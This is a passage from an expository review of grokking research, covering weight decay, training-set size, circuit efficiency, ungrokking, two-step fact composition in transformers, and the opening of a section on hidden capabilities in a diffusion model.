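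With a small training set and cross-entropy, a network fits its examples easily, enlarges its logits and stops learning before it finds the general rule. Weight decay prevents this by shrinking the weights at every step. A larger training set takes longer to fit, which leaves more time for useful learning. With squared error, the network cannot keep lowering the loss by enlarging its logits, because an output that overshoots its target raises the loss. Nanda and colleagues' result is therefore correct for their set-up, but it does not show that weight decay is necessary in general.

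Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of epochs, and Lyu and colleagues' result suggests that, even with perfect arithmetic, the wait for generalisation could have been impossibly long. Squared error doesn't always help either, since Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the squared-error settings where shallow ones did.

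### Is weight decay necessary?

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, conclude that it is not, from a model simple enough to analyse almost completely. The model has to classify inputs as +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, always has the right sign but is very small, with size ε. The other d inputs are random noise of ordinary size. The model's output is

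f = uv · (core feature) + w · (noise features),

where u, v and w are weights. It first fits the training labels using chance patterns in the noise. If there are fewer noise features than training examples, these patterns cannot fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error slowly increases uv. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ = εuv, the core feature's contribution, to the norm of the noise weights.

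Gning and Dohmatob calculate that, under squared error with weight decay λ, θ ends at 1 − λ/(εq), or at 0 if that is negative. Here q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features cannot explain. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1, and 95% test accuracy requires θ to reach about 0.83. For ε = 0.01, the model grokked without weight decay, but λ = 0.001 was enough to make θ end at 0 and prevent the model from generalising.

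*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) states that, as far as its authors know, grokking without weight decay can occur in classification but not in regression. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial regression task looks like a counterexample. The two positions are compatible if "fitting" means reaching zero training loss in one and only low training loss in the other. Under squared error, the gradient is zero once the fit is exact, so without weight decay the weights stop changing. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the training loss was low but not zero when the features changed, so training could continue.

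Weight decay can supply the missing error. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, calculated how much error it leaves after a network trained with squared error has fitted its examples. For a component of the right answer that the current features represent with strength Λ, the share left over is

Lλ/(Λ + Lλ),

where L is the number of layers in a simple network without bias terms. If L = 2 and λ = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 keeps 2% of its error, and one with Λ = 0.01 keeps 67%. The remaining error is therefore concentrated where the features are worst. In their theory it continues to strengthen those features while weight decay weakens them, and generalisation follows if the features become strong enough.

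This theory explains how weight decay can cause features to form, but Pracher and colleagues derive it only for λ above zero, so it does not show that features cannot form without weight decay. Whether grokking needs weight decay depends on what else keeps training going after the network fits the training data. A network can grok without weight decay when reducing the remaining loss still leads to useful corrections.

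### What the features reveal about the plateau

If a network generalises only because it forms new features late, then at the start of the plateau it had *not yet learned* the ability. In the polynomial task, one can check this almost exactly. Let w̄ be the average of the neurons' weight vectors and M the average of the tables wᵢwᵢᵀ. Kumar and colleagues show that the test loss is the sum of three terms:

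¼[(|β|² − αε Tr M)/D]² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D,

where Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they line up with β, and the third how much the network relies on the useless linear part.

The initial rise in test loss comes from the third term. If the early network had contained the rule and the linear part had merely overridden it, deleting the linear part would have revealed the rule. The formula gives the effect of this deletion without running it, because only the third term disappears. The second term began to fall only late, so an early deletion would have removed the rise but left a network whose weights were still not aligned with β. The early network therefore had no masked ability. Once the weights began to line up with β, the network had a partial ability.

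The evidence is good but limited, because the second term is part of the test loss, so its late fall is not an independent measurement. The runs with a very large α give more independent support. They had the same kind of training data, but their features stayed nearly fixed and their final test loss was poor, so the initial features were not enough.

Lyu and colleagues' multiplication table gives even clearer evidence, because its lazy solution puts zero in every unseen cell whose mirror image is also unseen. Deleting anything from that table could not recover the missing products, although the seen cells contain enough information to work them out.

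In Gning and Dohmatob's model, if θ is even slightly above zero, deleting all the noise weights gives 100% test accuracy before any training. Success after a deletion would therefore prove little about what the model had learned, as in sparse parity.

For modular addition, the measurements suggest a partial ability instead. Pracher and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel of a simple network and found that waves of the kind the Fourier circuit uses kept growing in the kernel after training accuracy peaked. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the circuit forms gradually. But the kernel describes how the outputs would respond to further training, not what the network can already compute. Pracher and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the kernel moved substantially before the changes that tracked generalisation more closely. They add that the timing of the jump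 cannot show that features were forming, because linear models with fixed features follow the same 1/(ηλ) law.

The explanation that grokking comes from a change from lazy to rich training is least certain for the transformer. Kumar and colleagues could remove its delay by lowering α, but with weight decay it departed from the lazy approximation early in training and still grokked. They therefore regard the change as a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalisation. In this network, the features may be changing even while the test score is flat.

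Such lazy plateaus may be uncommon outside these experiments. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that researchers have mostly found grokking in small algorithmic tasks, and have produced it on other data by greatly enlarging the initial weights, which is one way to make a network lazy.

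## Fewer training examples: the role of data size

Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network grokked only with a training set of intermediate size, and networks trained on modular addition behave similarly. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network with barely enough examples fitted them within 500 steps but reached 100% test accuracy only at about step 3,500. With fewer examples it never generalised, and with plenty it fitted the training set and generalised at almost the same time.

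Researchers have proposed two reasons for the minimum training set size. A small set may not contain enough information to determine the internal arrangement that the rule needs. Or it may contain enough, but the network may be able to memorise it with smaller weights than it needs to compute the rule, so weight decay favours memorising.

### When the examples determine the embeddings

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies how a very simple model arranges its inputs. The model gives each number a trainable embedding E, adds the embeddings of the two numbers, and passes the total to a small network, the decoder, which produces the answer. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same total for both sums, so a model that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right.

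The training examples can force such coincidences. Take ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 3, with 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2 in the training set. If the decoder gives different answers for different totals, fitting these examples requires

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ and E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂.

Together, the two equations space the embeddings evenly along a line, so E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂, and the model gets the unseen sum 1 + 3 right because it matches 2 + 2. Without 1 + 1 in the training set, the first equation disappears and E₁ + E₃ no longer has to equal 2E₂, so the model can get 1 + 3 wrong even though the missing example has a different answer.

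Liu, Kitouni and colleagues took the 55 distinct sums of the numbers 0 to 9 and calculated how likely a random training set is to force the embeddings into even spacing. The probability rises sharply when the training set contains around 40% of the sums, and in their experiments the embeddings began to line up at about that point. The theory treats learning as the gradual removal of deviations from even spacing. With more examples, the slowest deviation disappears faster, so generalisation comes sooner. The predicted times followed the same trend as the measured ones but did not match them exactly.

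The amount of data is only one influence. With 45 of the 55 sums for training, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy over 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy over 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
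| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

On a chart of these settings, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation. A decoder that learns fast fits the training sums before the embeddings become structured, and if it learns fast enough, the model never generalises. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues infer that grokking results from badly chosen settings. With strong dropout in the decoder, a transformer learning addition modulo 53 generalised in under 1,000 steps, without the delay.

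### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the cost in weight matters most. They treat the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises, and training as lowering the total

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2)P²,

where P is the weight norm. Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger logits still reduce the first term, but they need larger weights, which increase the second. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces per unit of weight norm. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one preserves the logits and reduces the penalty. Training can therefore keep changing the network long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

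On this account, three conditions together are enough for grokking:

- One circuit generalises and another only memorises, and both fit the training set.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers and training adjusts only its strength. The memorising table needs twice the weight norm of the general one to produce the same logits. To control how fast each circuit grows, they wrote its strength as a product of two numbers. Training changes one number at a rate proportional to the other, so a circuit whose second number starts near zero grows slowly at first. The general circuit became noticeable at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When they made the general circuit the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When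 both circuits developed at the same speed, the delay vanished. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

A larger training set makes a memorising circuit less efficient but leaves the efficiency of a general circuit unchanged. The general circuit already predicts the right answer for an added example, so it does not have to change. The memorising circuit almost never does, so it needs more weight to store the example.

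Suppose, for example, that for logits of a given size, a stored list adds 1 to P² for each example, while the rule adds 1,000 however many examples there are. With 600 examples, the weight penalty is 300λ for the list and 500λ for the rule, so memorising has the lower penalty. With 2,000 examples, the list's penalty rises to 1,000λ, while the rule's is still 500λ. The penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this example. Changing λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the critical size stays the same, although the change can affect how long the network takes to generalise.

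### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113.

They first tested how efficiency depends on the number of training examples. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. To get networks that only generalise, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from waves of the kind the Fourier circuit produces. As predicted, memorising more examples took a larger weight norm for logits of the same size, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on the number of examples. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights, possibly because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

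The most surprising prediction is that a network that has already generalised should shift back towards memorising if it is trained further on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorising is then the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 cells of the addition table and then continued on a small subset. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy held up on larger subsets but fell almost to zero below a fairly sharp threshold. Networks retrained on 800 to 1,000 cells, or 6–8% of the table, ended with a test accuracy of about 70%.

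The networks retrained on the larger subsets still got thousands of sums right that were no longer in their training data. They could in principle have stored these as a list during the first stage, which used the whole table, but weight decay would have erased a list that the loss no longer reinforced. The networks that failed forgot after examples were removed, with nothing new to learn, unlike networks that lose an old task while learning another.

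The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect the threshold. The curves for different strengths nearly overlapped. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tables. Test accuracy often fell nearly to zero, and in most cases the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

The last prediction has weaker support. Near the critical size, the two circuits might share the weight, so a new network would improve late but only partly. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*. The theory allows it but doesn't require it, since training could also settle on one circuit. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with clear semi-grokking, including one at 83% test accuracy. Another network, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then jumped to 100%. They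 guess that many of the partial cases would also have generalised fully with more training. It is therefore hard to tell a lasting mixture of the two circuits from very slow ordinary grokking.

Ungrokking also helps to separate the two explanations of the minimum. In Liu, Kitouni and colleagues' theory, evenly spaced embeddings satisfy the equations imposed by any set of training sums. Removing examples only removes equations, which gives a network no reason to leave an arrangement it already has, whereas the efficiency explanation does provide a reason. Both explanations can be right, because a network needs enough information to find the arrangement and may still lose it afterwards.

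Efficiency does not explain every loss of generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy collapsed after about ten million steps of training without weight decay on the *original* training set. Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, and they say its biggest limitation is that it does not cover grokking without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

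### Why there is no single critical size

A network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% test accuracy, more than twice as many as a network that had already grokked. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

They also found that, on small training sets, networks that started from grokked weights always reached a lower training loss than networks that started at random. So between about 1,000 and 2,000 examples, networks that start at random seem to miss a better solution. The ungrokking threshold is probably closer to the dataset size at which the circuits are equally efficient, whereas the larger number also reflects how hard the general circuit is to find.

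*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a reason for this dependence on history. It describes a network as stuck behind a barrier in the loss until random variation between small batches carries it across. A network already on the far side would have no barrier to cross. However, Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their networks had no such variation. The mechanism as it stands therefore cannot explain their result.

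### Ample data with a scarce part

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that the total number of examples matters less than a mismatch between the training and test sets. They generated artificial points in four classes, each with two subclasses, and trained networks to name the class. They made some subclasses rare in the training set but not in the test set. With one rare subclass per class, at a hundredth of the normal frequency, a training set of 4,000 points has about 10 examples of each rare subclass and 990 of each common one.

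Networks grokked even with 4,000 or 5,000 training points when the imbalance was this extreme. When a subclass was missing, their test accuracy plateaued at a mediocre level. In a second dataset, where the subclasses of a class lie close together, the networks generalised late even to subclasses they had never seen. Test accuracy can therefore rise late because a network extends what it learned about common cases to rare ones.

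Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the mismatch causes grokking and that small samples are only one way to produce it. But they also multiplied all the initial weights by eight, which can itself delay generalisation, so their experiments do not isolate the mismatch. Large initial weights are probably not enough to cause the delay on their own. In Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok* experiments on handwritten digits, such weights delayed generalisation with 1,000 images but not with the full training set. With the full set, the training loss rises at large weight norms much as the test loss does, so a network cannot fit the images at those norms without also generalising. Carvalho and colleagues' result is compatible with Varma and colleagues' account if one counts only the examples that bear on the missing pattern, because ten examples of a subclass are few however many other points the training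 set contains.

### When memorising is the slower process

Grokking also requires a network to memorise faster than it generalises, and whether it does depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half the table for division modulo a prime. They measured how long each size of network took to generalise and, separately, how long it took to fit an equally large set of random answers, which it could only memorise.

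Small networks often generalised with no delay. Song and Ye measured a storage capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising the 5,671 training equations for p = 107 takes roughly 49,000 weights. At least one of their ten networks with about 137,000 weights generalised immediately, even though it had enough room to memorise the equations, because the rule was quicker to learn.

As networks grow, both processes speed up, but memorising speeds up more. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also found that larger networks could memorise more random answers. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times became equal closely tracked the size at which all ten runs first showed a delay (a rank correlation of 0.988). However, the delay appeared in networks about a third smaller than those in which the two times were equal.

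Larger primes also mean more training data. From their fitted formulas, Song and Ye predicted that above p ≈ 168, or about 14,000 training equations, no network size would show a delay in every run. The range of sizes that always showed a delay narrowed as predicted. There were five exceptions, the last at p = 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. However, they count even a one-epoch delay as grokking, and the shortest delays near the boundary were only a few epochs. Their result explains which process finishes first, but it doesn't explain why the delay can last a thousand times longer than memorising takes.

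More data does not always make generalisation faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained transformers on a method for aligning two strings of DNA letters. Given two five-letter strings, the network must produce a table of 36 scores, all correct. The transformers generalised in the fewest steps with an intermediate number of examples and took longer with more. On three-digit multiplication, more examples helped up to a point and then made little difference.

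To find out why, So and colleagues turned to a simpler task, Rule 90. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and in the next row it becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. As in sparse parity, one neighbour alone gives no information about the answer. In a small random sample, however, a neighbour and the answer will by chance agree slightly more or less than half the time. The typical correlation is about 1/√N for N examples, or 0.07 with 200 examples and 0.007 with 20,000. So and colleagues propose that training can start from these accidental correlations, which shrink as the sample grows.

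They tested the idea by training on rows with too many ones, which makes single neighbours informative. When tested on ordinary rows, the networks now learned the rule in fewer steps on the larger datasets. In a second experiment, the networks took longer on average to fit 2,000 examples after the accidental correlations were removed from the first step of the rule. These results support the explanation for Rule 90, but So and colleagues have not measured such correlations in the alignment task, where they first found the slowdown.

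Another of their experiments helps show whether memorisation can hide a rule the network has learned. They added four random bits to each alignment table in the training set. The network can predict these bits only by memorising them, so its accuracy on them roughly measures memorisation. Early in training, the difference between its accuracy on the tables and its accuracy on the random bits was about equal to its accuracy on new inputs. The part of the rule that helped with the training examples therefore already worked on unseen ones, which suggests that memorisation was hiding little, if any, ability at that stage.

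### Is the general circuit erased or outweighed?

An ungrokked network once generalised, but its test accuracy has since fallen. Its ability to generalise is masked if the general circuit is still in the weights, and lost if weight decay has removed it. Varma and colleagues' theory allows both outcomes. In their simplified model, the best solution either keeps a mixture of the general and memorising circuits or drops the less efficient one, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights.

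On subsets of 800 to 1,000 examples, some of the general circuit must survive, because the networks get about 70% of the untrained sums right and guessing would get fewer than 1%. Final test accuracy also declines smoothly as the subset shrinks, as we would expect if memorised answers outweigh the circuit on more and more sums. Networks whose test accuracy ends near zero provide no evidence that the circuit survives.

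Varma and colleagues tried to measure the two circuits after ungrokking. They treated waves in a + b − c as the general circuit's contribution to the logits, and everything else as memorisation. The ratio between the two rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the subset grew. They warn that this method tends to overestimate the general circuit. Like Nanda and colleagues' filter, it works on the whole table at once, so even a network that had only stored 800 answers would appear to have a small general circuit. A small general contribution after ungrokking therefore does not prove that the circuit survived.

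There is indirect evidence that a network can contain general structure even when its output reflects memorisation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined simple networks that learned modular addition with so many wrong answers in the training data that they did not generalise, reaching an accuracy of only 0.40%. Their input weights nevertheless formed waves whose positions were related in the way the addition rule requires. Idealised networks that the researchers built from these positions reached 95.8%. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. But they also supplied clean waves to the idealised networks, so the result shows that the original weights contained useful information, not that the original networks had a working circuit. None of these networks had grokked and then ungrokked.

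Two tests would provide more evidence. Researchers could keep only the key frequencies in an ungrokked network, filtering each unseen sum separately, and count the right answers. They could also retrain the network on a larger part of the table and compare its speed with that of a network that had memorised the same subset but had never grokked. Varma and colleagues report neither test, and nobody else seems to have published one.

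Relearning tests exist for other kinds of forgetting. *Lost but not erased* (2026) retrained speech models on a language they had learned first and then lost, and counted the steps they needed to reach a set accuracy. The researchers then swapped layers between models to find where the relearning advantage came from. Such comparisons must rule out a head start from incomplete forgetting. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), the models had forgotten some facts only partly, so they began relearning with a higher score than the control models, and this head start was larger than the measured gain from relearning. The gain remained after a statistical correction for the starting scores, but the paper does not claim to have removed every difference. A test of ungrokking could largely avoid unequal starting scores by using networks whose test accuracy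 had fallen almost to zero.

Fast relearning would still not show that the ability was masked. A network that had kept only part of the ability might also relearn addition quickly. For example, it might still arrange its numbers in circles but have lost the later steps of the computation, in which case no deletion could make it add. Only the test with the key frequencies could show that a complete circuit was still there.

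## Two-step facts: what a grokked transformer can and cannot do

Someone who knows that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cork can work out where Anna's mother was born, and can combine any other two linked facts in the same way. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers can learn to draw such conclusions without writing out the middle step. The transformers learned to do this only by grokking. For one of the two kinds of conclusion tested, the ability did not extend to every fact they had learned.

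### Composing two facts

Wang and colleagues invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts linking it to other randomly chosen entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. As in the division table, every entity and relation is an arbitrary symbol. For a single fact, the network receives the symbols for "Anna, mother" and must answer "Beth". For a conclusion, it receives "Anna, mother, birthplace" and must answer "Cork". Beth, the middle entity, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

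The training set contained all 40,000 single facts. It also contained some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of facts, but only pairs drawn from 38,000 of them (the combined facts). The other 2,000 (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own. Wang and colleagues then tested the network on unseen conclusions from two combined facts and on conclusions from two isolated facts.

The main network, an eight-layer transformer, fitted over 99% of its training set after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen conclusions from combined facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. Its accuracy on conclusions from isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

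### The ratio of conclusions to single facts

The length of the delay depended on the ratio

φ = (conclusions in the training set) / (combined single facts).

In the main run φ was 7.2, or about 274,000 conclusions. Networks trained at a higher φ generalised sooner. At φ = 18, accuracy on unseen conclusions reached 96.7% before the network finished fitting its training set, so there was no grokking delay.

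When Wang and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding entities while holding φ at 9, the gap in epochs between fitting and generalising stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

The two ideas can be reconciled. Each combined fact leads to an entity with about 19 combined facts, so about 722,000 conclusions are possible (38,000 × 19). A φ of 7.2 covers 38% of them, and a φ of 18 covers 95%. The ratio therefore corresponds to the share of the table in modular addition. Varma and colleagues' critical size applies to a fixed task, whereas adding entities enlarges both the task and the training set.

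Wang and colleagues explain their result by circuit efficiency, which they measure roughly by the number of facts a solution has to store. Memorising requires storing each single fact and each training conclusion, about 314,000 items at φ = 7.2 and 724,000 at φ = 18. A network that composes facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items, whatever φ is. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same. Stronger weight decay also made generalisation happen earlier, as this explanation predicts.

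### Which layers do what

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find the circuit. The logit lens applies the network's output weights to an intermediate state to see which symbol scores highest. Causal tracing changes one symbol in the question, records the resulting intermediate state, and inserts it into a run on the original question. If the answer changes, it depended on that state.

After grokking, the transformer retrieves the first fact in the layers below layer 5 and the second fact in the layers above it. The lower layers make "Beth" readable at the position of the symbol "mother", while the symbol "birthplace" reaches layer 5 at its own position. The upper layers then use "Beth" and "birthplace" to produce "Cork".

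The lower half was in place early, since Beth was readable at layer 5 from the start of the plateau. But replacing the state that encoded Beth hardly affected the answer at first and had a much larger effect later. "Birthplace" also became easier to read at layer 5 as grokking went on. Wang and colleagues infer that the network had mostly stored its training conclusions directly and was gradually building the second step.

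That Beth was readable so early is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The transformer reads from left to right, so at "mother" it has processed only "Anna, mother", a single-fact question it had already learned to answer. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out this overlap in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They also tested whether later layers could use such a state. In a similar network that had not yet generalised, the middle entity was readable for 92% of combined facts. They then moved its state into a different question. For example, if Beth's state is moved into "Carl, father, employer", a network that can use it should answer with Beth's employer. This almost never worked before the network generalised.

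During the plateau, the network probably had a partial ability to compose the combined facts, though the tracing experiments do not quite rule out a complete ability masked by stored answers. Wang and colleagues traced questions from the training set, whose answers the network had stored, and counted only changes in the top answer, so they could have missed a complete but weak circuit. The gradual change in how readable "birthplace" was suggests that the circuit was unfinished, but they did not remove the stored answers to check.

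### Why isolated facts fail

Wang and colleagues attribute the limit to where the network stores its facts. The lower layers need all the individual facts, because the network has to answer single-fact questions. The upper layers need a separate copy of any fact used as a second step, but training pushes them to store only the facts used that way in the training conclusions. If Beth's birthplace is an isolated fact, the upper layers have no copy of it.

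Two further results support this. On questions about isolated facts, layer 5 contained the right middle entity and the right second relation, so the failure must come later. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer whose first four layers shared weights with its last four, so a fact stored in one half was available in the other. With φ = 12.6, this network did generalise to isolated facts, though much more slowly than to combined ones.

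Ye and colleagues tested the two steps separately. With enough training, their network could use an isolated fact as the first step of a conclusion if the second step was a combined fact. It never learned to use a combined fact as the first step and an isolated fact as the second. It learned the first kind of conclusion when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were.

In another experiment, the researchers removed certain facts from the second step of every training conclusion but left them in other roles. The network then failed on unseen conclusions that needed those facts as the second step, but did no worse on the others. It had learned to use particular facts as second steps rather than a rule that works for any stored fact. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a remedy consistent with this explanation. Training on single facts placed in the position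 where the network processes second steps can extend composition to isolated facts.

An ordinary grokked transformer can still produce "Cork" if it is asked two questions. "Anna, mother" gives "Beth", and "Beth, birthplace" gives "Cork". But the questioner then carries "Beth" from the first question to the second, a step the network cannot perform internally. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to write out the middle entity reached nearly 100% on isolated facts. That training added examples of the intermediate step, so its success does not show that the original models had a hidden ability to compose the facts internally.

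### Comparing two facts

The second kind of conclusion Wang and colleagues studied was comparison. They gave each of 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. If Anna's age is 7 and Beth's is 12, the network should answer "younger" to the question "age, Anna, Beth". As before, they kept some of the single facts out of all training comparisons, this time 10%.

The network grokked this task as well, but this time its accuracy also rose on the isolated facts. This is because of its circuit, in which the layers up to layer 5 look up both ages, each at the position of its own entity, and the layers above compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can use the same stored copy of the facts, which includes the isolated ones. The upper layers need only the order of the 20 values, which they can learn from the combined facts.

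In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some people's ages and gave only some of their comparisons with other people. Suppose Anna is older than Carl, who is 12, and Beth is younger than Dora, who is 9. Then Anna is older than Beth, although the training set gives neither age. A grokked transformer got 99.3% of such questions right. It also gave most of the missing ages correctly, which nobody had trained it to do.

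Wang and colleagues compared the grokked transformer with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored at most 37.3%, against about 33% for guessing. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and received the facts in a prompt rather than through training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### A late rise without the expected circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that a network can come to handle isolated facts late in training without having built the two-step circuit. They used the same invented world with φ = 18 and transformers whose layers share weights, since such transformers can learn to compose isolated facts.

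Without further help, the network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right middle entity became readable on questions about isolated facts. The network then learned to use it, and accuracy levelled off after about a million steps.

He and colleagues also trained networks with additional conclusions, each of which combined one isolated fact with one combined fact. None of these additions was itself a test question. Afterwards they taught the networks 2,000 new facts and tested whether the networks could combine them with old ones:

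| Role of isolated facts in the added conclusions | Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts | Middle entity readable? | Use of new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusions added | Rises late | Yes | As first step only |
| First and second step | Rises within 300,000 steps | Yes | As first step only |
| Second step only | Rises late | No | Fails |

The network in the last row has the accuracy curve of grokking, but when the network answers correctly, the middle entity cannot be read from it. He et al. call such a network "fake grokked".

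The network might represent the middle entity in a form that the logit lens misses, so failing to read it does not prove that it is absent. Ye and colleagues' results also show that a state can be readable without being usable. The order in which things become readable can mislead as well. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites work that found information about the answer at earlier layers than the middle entity.

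The test with new facts is therefore the more important evidence. He and his colleagues fine-tuned each network on the 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the conclusions that follow from the old facts alone. The "fake grokked" network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with what it had learned before. The networks with a readable middle entity could use a new fact as a first step almost immediately. All the networks had performed comparably on the original test.

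Even the better networks failed when they needed the new fact for the second step, although they recovered the right middle entity. Their layers share weights, so the failure cannot be entirely due to the upper layers lacking a copy of the fact. He and colleagues describe a mismatch in ordinary transformers between the form in which early layers produce the middle entity and the form that later layers can use. A similar mismatch may remain here, with the network able to look up the new fact from an input symbol but not yet from an internal state.

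He and colleagues conclude that grokking adds memorised facts to a reasoning path that already exists for combined facts, and that waiting for grokking is unnecessary if the training data contains enough conclusions. The second claim is well supported, because the network in the middle row reached the same result sooner. The first claim depends on their choice of φ. At φ = 18, Wang and colleagues' network also learned combined facts without delay, so one would expect the path to exist early. At lower ratios, Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the path was still forming during the plateau. He and colleagues also tried only a few ways of adding conclusions, and they do not know in general which ones prevent the circuit from forming.

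### Real questions

He and colleagues mention earlier research that used extra data to induce grokking in a small transformer. The transformer learned from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions whose answers require several facts from Wikipedia. The collection has only about one conclusion for every two single facts. A network trained on its original comparison questions reached 100% training accuracy but showed no late improvement on new combinations.

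The researchers then had a language model generate more facts and conclusions. For comparison, where a typical question asks whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 single facts and 60 conclusions to 1,000 and 8,000, so φ rose to 8. For composition, they went from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000, for a φ of 6.25. The best of three runs gave these accuracies:

| Task | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
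|---|---|---|
| Comparison, without grokking | 70% | 59% |
| Comparison, after grokking | 100% | 96% |
| Composition, without grokking | – | 3% |
| Composition, after grokking | 93% | 7% |

As in the invented world, the model could handle new combinations for comparison but not for composition. The figures are for facts written as short triplets, such as "Paris, country, France". With whole Wikipedia paragraphs, the model learned more slowly and improved modestly on new combinations.

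After the expansion, most of the training data was synthetic, and some of the generated facts may have been false. The expansion increased both φ and the size of the training set, so their effects cannot be separated. The researchers also did not trace the circuit inside these networks, and it cannot be identified from the accuracy curve used for comparison.

### What the rise in accuracy justifies

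A late rise in accuracy on unseen conclusions is good evidence that a network is doing more than retrieving stored answers, but how much more depends on how the experimenter chose the unseen cases. If Wang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of holding back only a random sample of conclusions, they would have measured nearly 100% on composition and missed the zero on isolated facts. That score would have been evidence that the network can draw new conclusions from facts it combined in training, but not that it can combine any facts it has learned.

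When an ordinary transformer fails on a question that needs an isolated fact as its second step, the evidence suggests an ability not yet learned rather than a hidden one, even though the network answers both single-fact questions correctly. Its upper layers never had a copy of that fact, and deleting stored answers could not supply one. A stronger claim about composition would need tests that place isolated facts in each step separately, and that teach the network new facts and then ask it to combine them.

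## Image generation: an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out

The transformers trained on invented facts accepted only one form of question, so nobody could test whether they would have done better if asked differently. An image generator's prompt can be a list of adjustable numbers, so there are several ways to ask for the same thing. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used this to look for hidden abilities during training. At some stages, their network drew the right picture when they exaggerated the prompt or changed the network's internal state, but not when they prompted it normally.

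### Small blue circles

The network is a small diffusion model. During training, such a model receives pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. Here the prompt was a few numbers instead of text. They gave a circle's size and its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue.

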